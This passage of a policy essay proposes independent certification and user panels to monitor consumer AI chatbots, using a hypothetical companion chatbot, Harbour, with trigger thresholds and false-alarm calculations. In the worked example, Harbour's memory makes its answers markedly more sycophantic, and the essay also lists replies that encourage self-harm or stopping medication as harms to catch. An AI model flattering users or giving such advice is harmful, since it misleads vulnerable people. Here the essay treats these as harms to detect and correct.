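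The commission recommended something close to that trade in September 2026. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes staged authorisation, similar to Britain's L-plate system for learner drivers. A new model would first be used under close supervision, then gain fuller authorisation if it performed well in real use. The commission also wants continuous monitoring throughout a device's life, a searchable public record of safety problems, and stronger enforcement powers. The government had not yet responded when the commission published its report.

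A panel could provide some of the evidence for moving from one stage to the next. But the proposals are for medical devices, so they would not cover Harbour. At one of its meetings, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare did discuss oversight of AI sold directly to consumers.

### Proposals for independent certifiers

Some researchers and legislators want private organisations to do the continued checking, under public supervision. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the government would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licences.

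California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems and to withdraw certificates from systems that no longer met the standard. Certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

Both plans could encourage companies to hire the most lenient certifier. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to notice this, which requires evidence independent of the certifiers. A publicly funded panel could supply it. If users of chatbots certified by one organisation fared much worse than similar users of chatbots certified by another, the government would have reason to investigate the first organisation.

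A company can also pay for certification without choosing the certifier. For some high-risk systems, the EU's July amendment makes the Commission responsible for the assessment before sale. The Commission delegates the work to an approved testing organisation, and the company pays for it.

### A trigger scheme for Harbour

Suppose an independent certifier approves the chatbot Harbour for sale on 1 March, on condition that a panel starts the same day. Because Harbour is new, the organisers can recruit 2,000 people from its waiting list. A random 1,000 get access immediately and the others wait twelve weeks. Everyone answers a short questionnaire every fortnight. People who are waiting may use other chatbots, so the organisers are comparing Harbour with whatever people would otherwise have used.

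The certifier publishes the thresholds before anyone joins the panel. The main outcome is "losing touch", defined as seeing friends less than half as often as at the start in two successive waves.

| What happens | Response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Losing touch is at least 2 percentage points more common among Harbour users | Investigation | 14 days |
| Harbour's memory raises sycophantic answers by more than 10 points in a replay test | Fix and retest | 30 days |
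| The maker changes the model, memory system or hidden instructions substantially | Retest | Before general release |
| Harbour encourages self-harm, or tells someone to stop taking prescribed medication | Certifier contacts the maker and restricts the feature | Same day |
| The maker misses a deadline, withholds records or fails a retest | Suspension of the certificate | Immediately |

By week six, 78 of the 1,000 Harbour users and 51 of the 1,000 people waiting have lost touch. The gap is 2.7 percentage points, so the certifier opens an investigation but does not yet announce that Harbour is harmful.

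With members' consent, the organisers read transcripts and run replay tests, and the maker supplies its version records. Harbour's answers to a set of advice questions are sycophantic 35 percent of the time without a memory profile and 52 percent of the time with one. With 1,000 answers in each condition, the margin of error on the difference is about four points, so the 17-point increase is clearly over the limit.

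The maker changes the memory system to store Harbour's objections as well as users' complaints. In the retest, memory raises the rate by only four points, and the certifier updates the certificate to cover the new version. The panel continues because the retest does not show that sycophancy caused people to lose touch, or that they will start seeing their friends again. If the gap is as wide six weeks later, the investigators probably fixed the wrong thing.

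The certifier, not the maker, has to decide which cases count. Wood describes a March 2026 FDA warning letter to the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, which had left out one report because of an assumption about what caused the problem. The company had also rejected a case involving a death because an identifier was missing, but inspectors later found the identifier in the company's files.

The scheme also needs a rule for missing answers. If fewer than 85 percent of either group respond to the final wave, the certifier could treat the result as inconclusive and require another panel.

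During a suspension, the certifier could stop new sign-ups or return existing users to the last version that passed. Harbour should not be switched off overnight, because the Replika case showed how an abrupt change can distress attached users. If certification is voluntary, the certifier can directly do no more than withdraw its mark, and stopping sign-ups would require a law or a contract with the maker. Withdrawing the mark would matter to a school or hospital that buys only certified systems, but Dana might never notice.

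### False alarms

A chatbot that harms nobody will sometimes cross the threshold by chance. If 5 percent of people in both groups would lose touch anyway, about 2 percent of waves will show a gap of 2 points or more against Harbour. Over six waves, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about 11 percent. A regulator running the scheme for 50 harmless chatbots should expect up to six needless investigations.

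That seems tolerable if an investigation means two weeks of reading and testing, but not if each one leads to a suspension or a frightening headline. Before suspending a certificate because of lost friendships, the certifier could require a second panel with new members to cross the same threshold in a single planned wave. A harmless chatbot would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of failing both.

This protection makes real problems easier to miss. If Harbour raised the rate from 5 to 8 percent, a single wave would detect the increase about 82 percent of the time, but two separate panels would both detect it only 67 percent of the time. A second panel also takes another twelve weeks. In the meantime, the certifier could ask the maker to switch off memory for new users, which is a much smaller penalty than suspension and easy to reverse.

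Tracking more outcomes also produces more false alarms. With ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, a single wave would produce at least one false alarm about 18 percent of the time. The certifier should therefore allow only one or two outcomes to trigger action automatically and treat the rest as leads to investigate.

### The burden on small makers

A company with 5,000 users could not easily recruit 2,000 of them, and a panel might cost more than the company's revenue. If only large companies could afford certification, the scheme would protect them from competition. Industry respondents to the British call for evidence warned that excessive rules could hold back useful technology.

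If companies paid into a pooled fund in proportion to their users, a $1 million panel covering a market of 50 million users would cost two cents a user, and a company with 5,000 users would pay $100. But if the organisers also recruited in proportion to users, a panel of 2,000 would probably include nobody from that company. They would have to recruit extra users of small products that look risky, and rely on replay tests and spontaneous reports for the other small products.

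An exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, because a small companion app whose users talk to it for hours every night may need a panel more than a recipe assistant with five million users. The July amendment to the AI Act lets small independent companies simplify parts of their quality management, provided that this does not reduce the level of protection. A certifier could similarly give small makers standard forms, shared software and a longer interval between routine waves, while keeping the same-day rule for dangerous replies.
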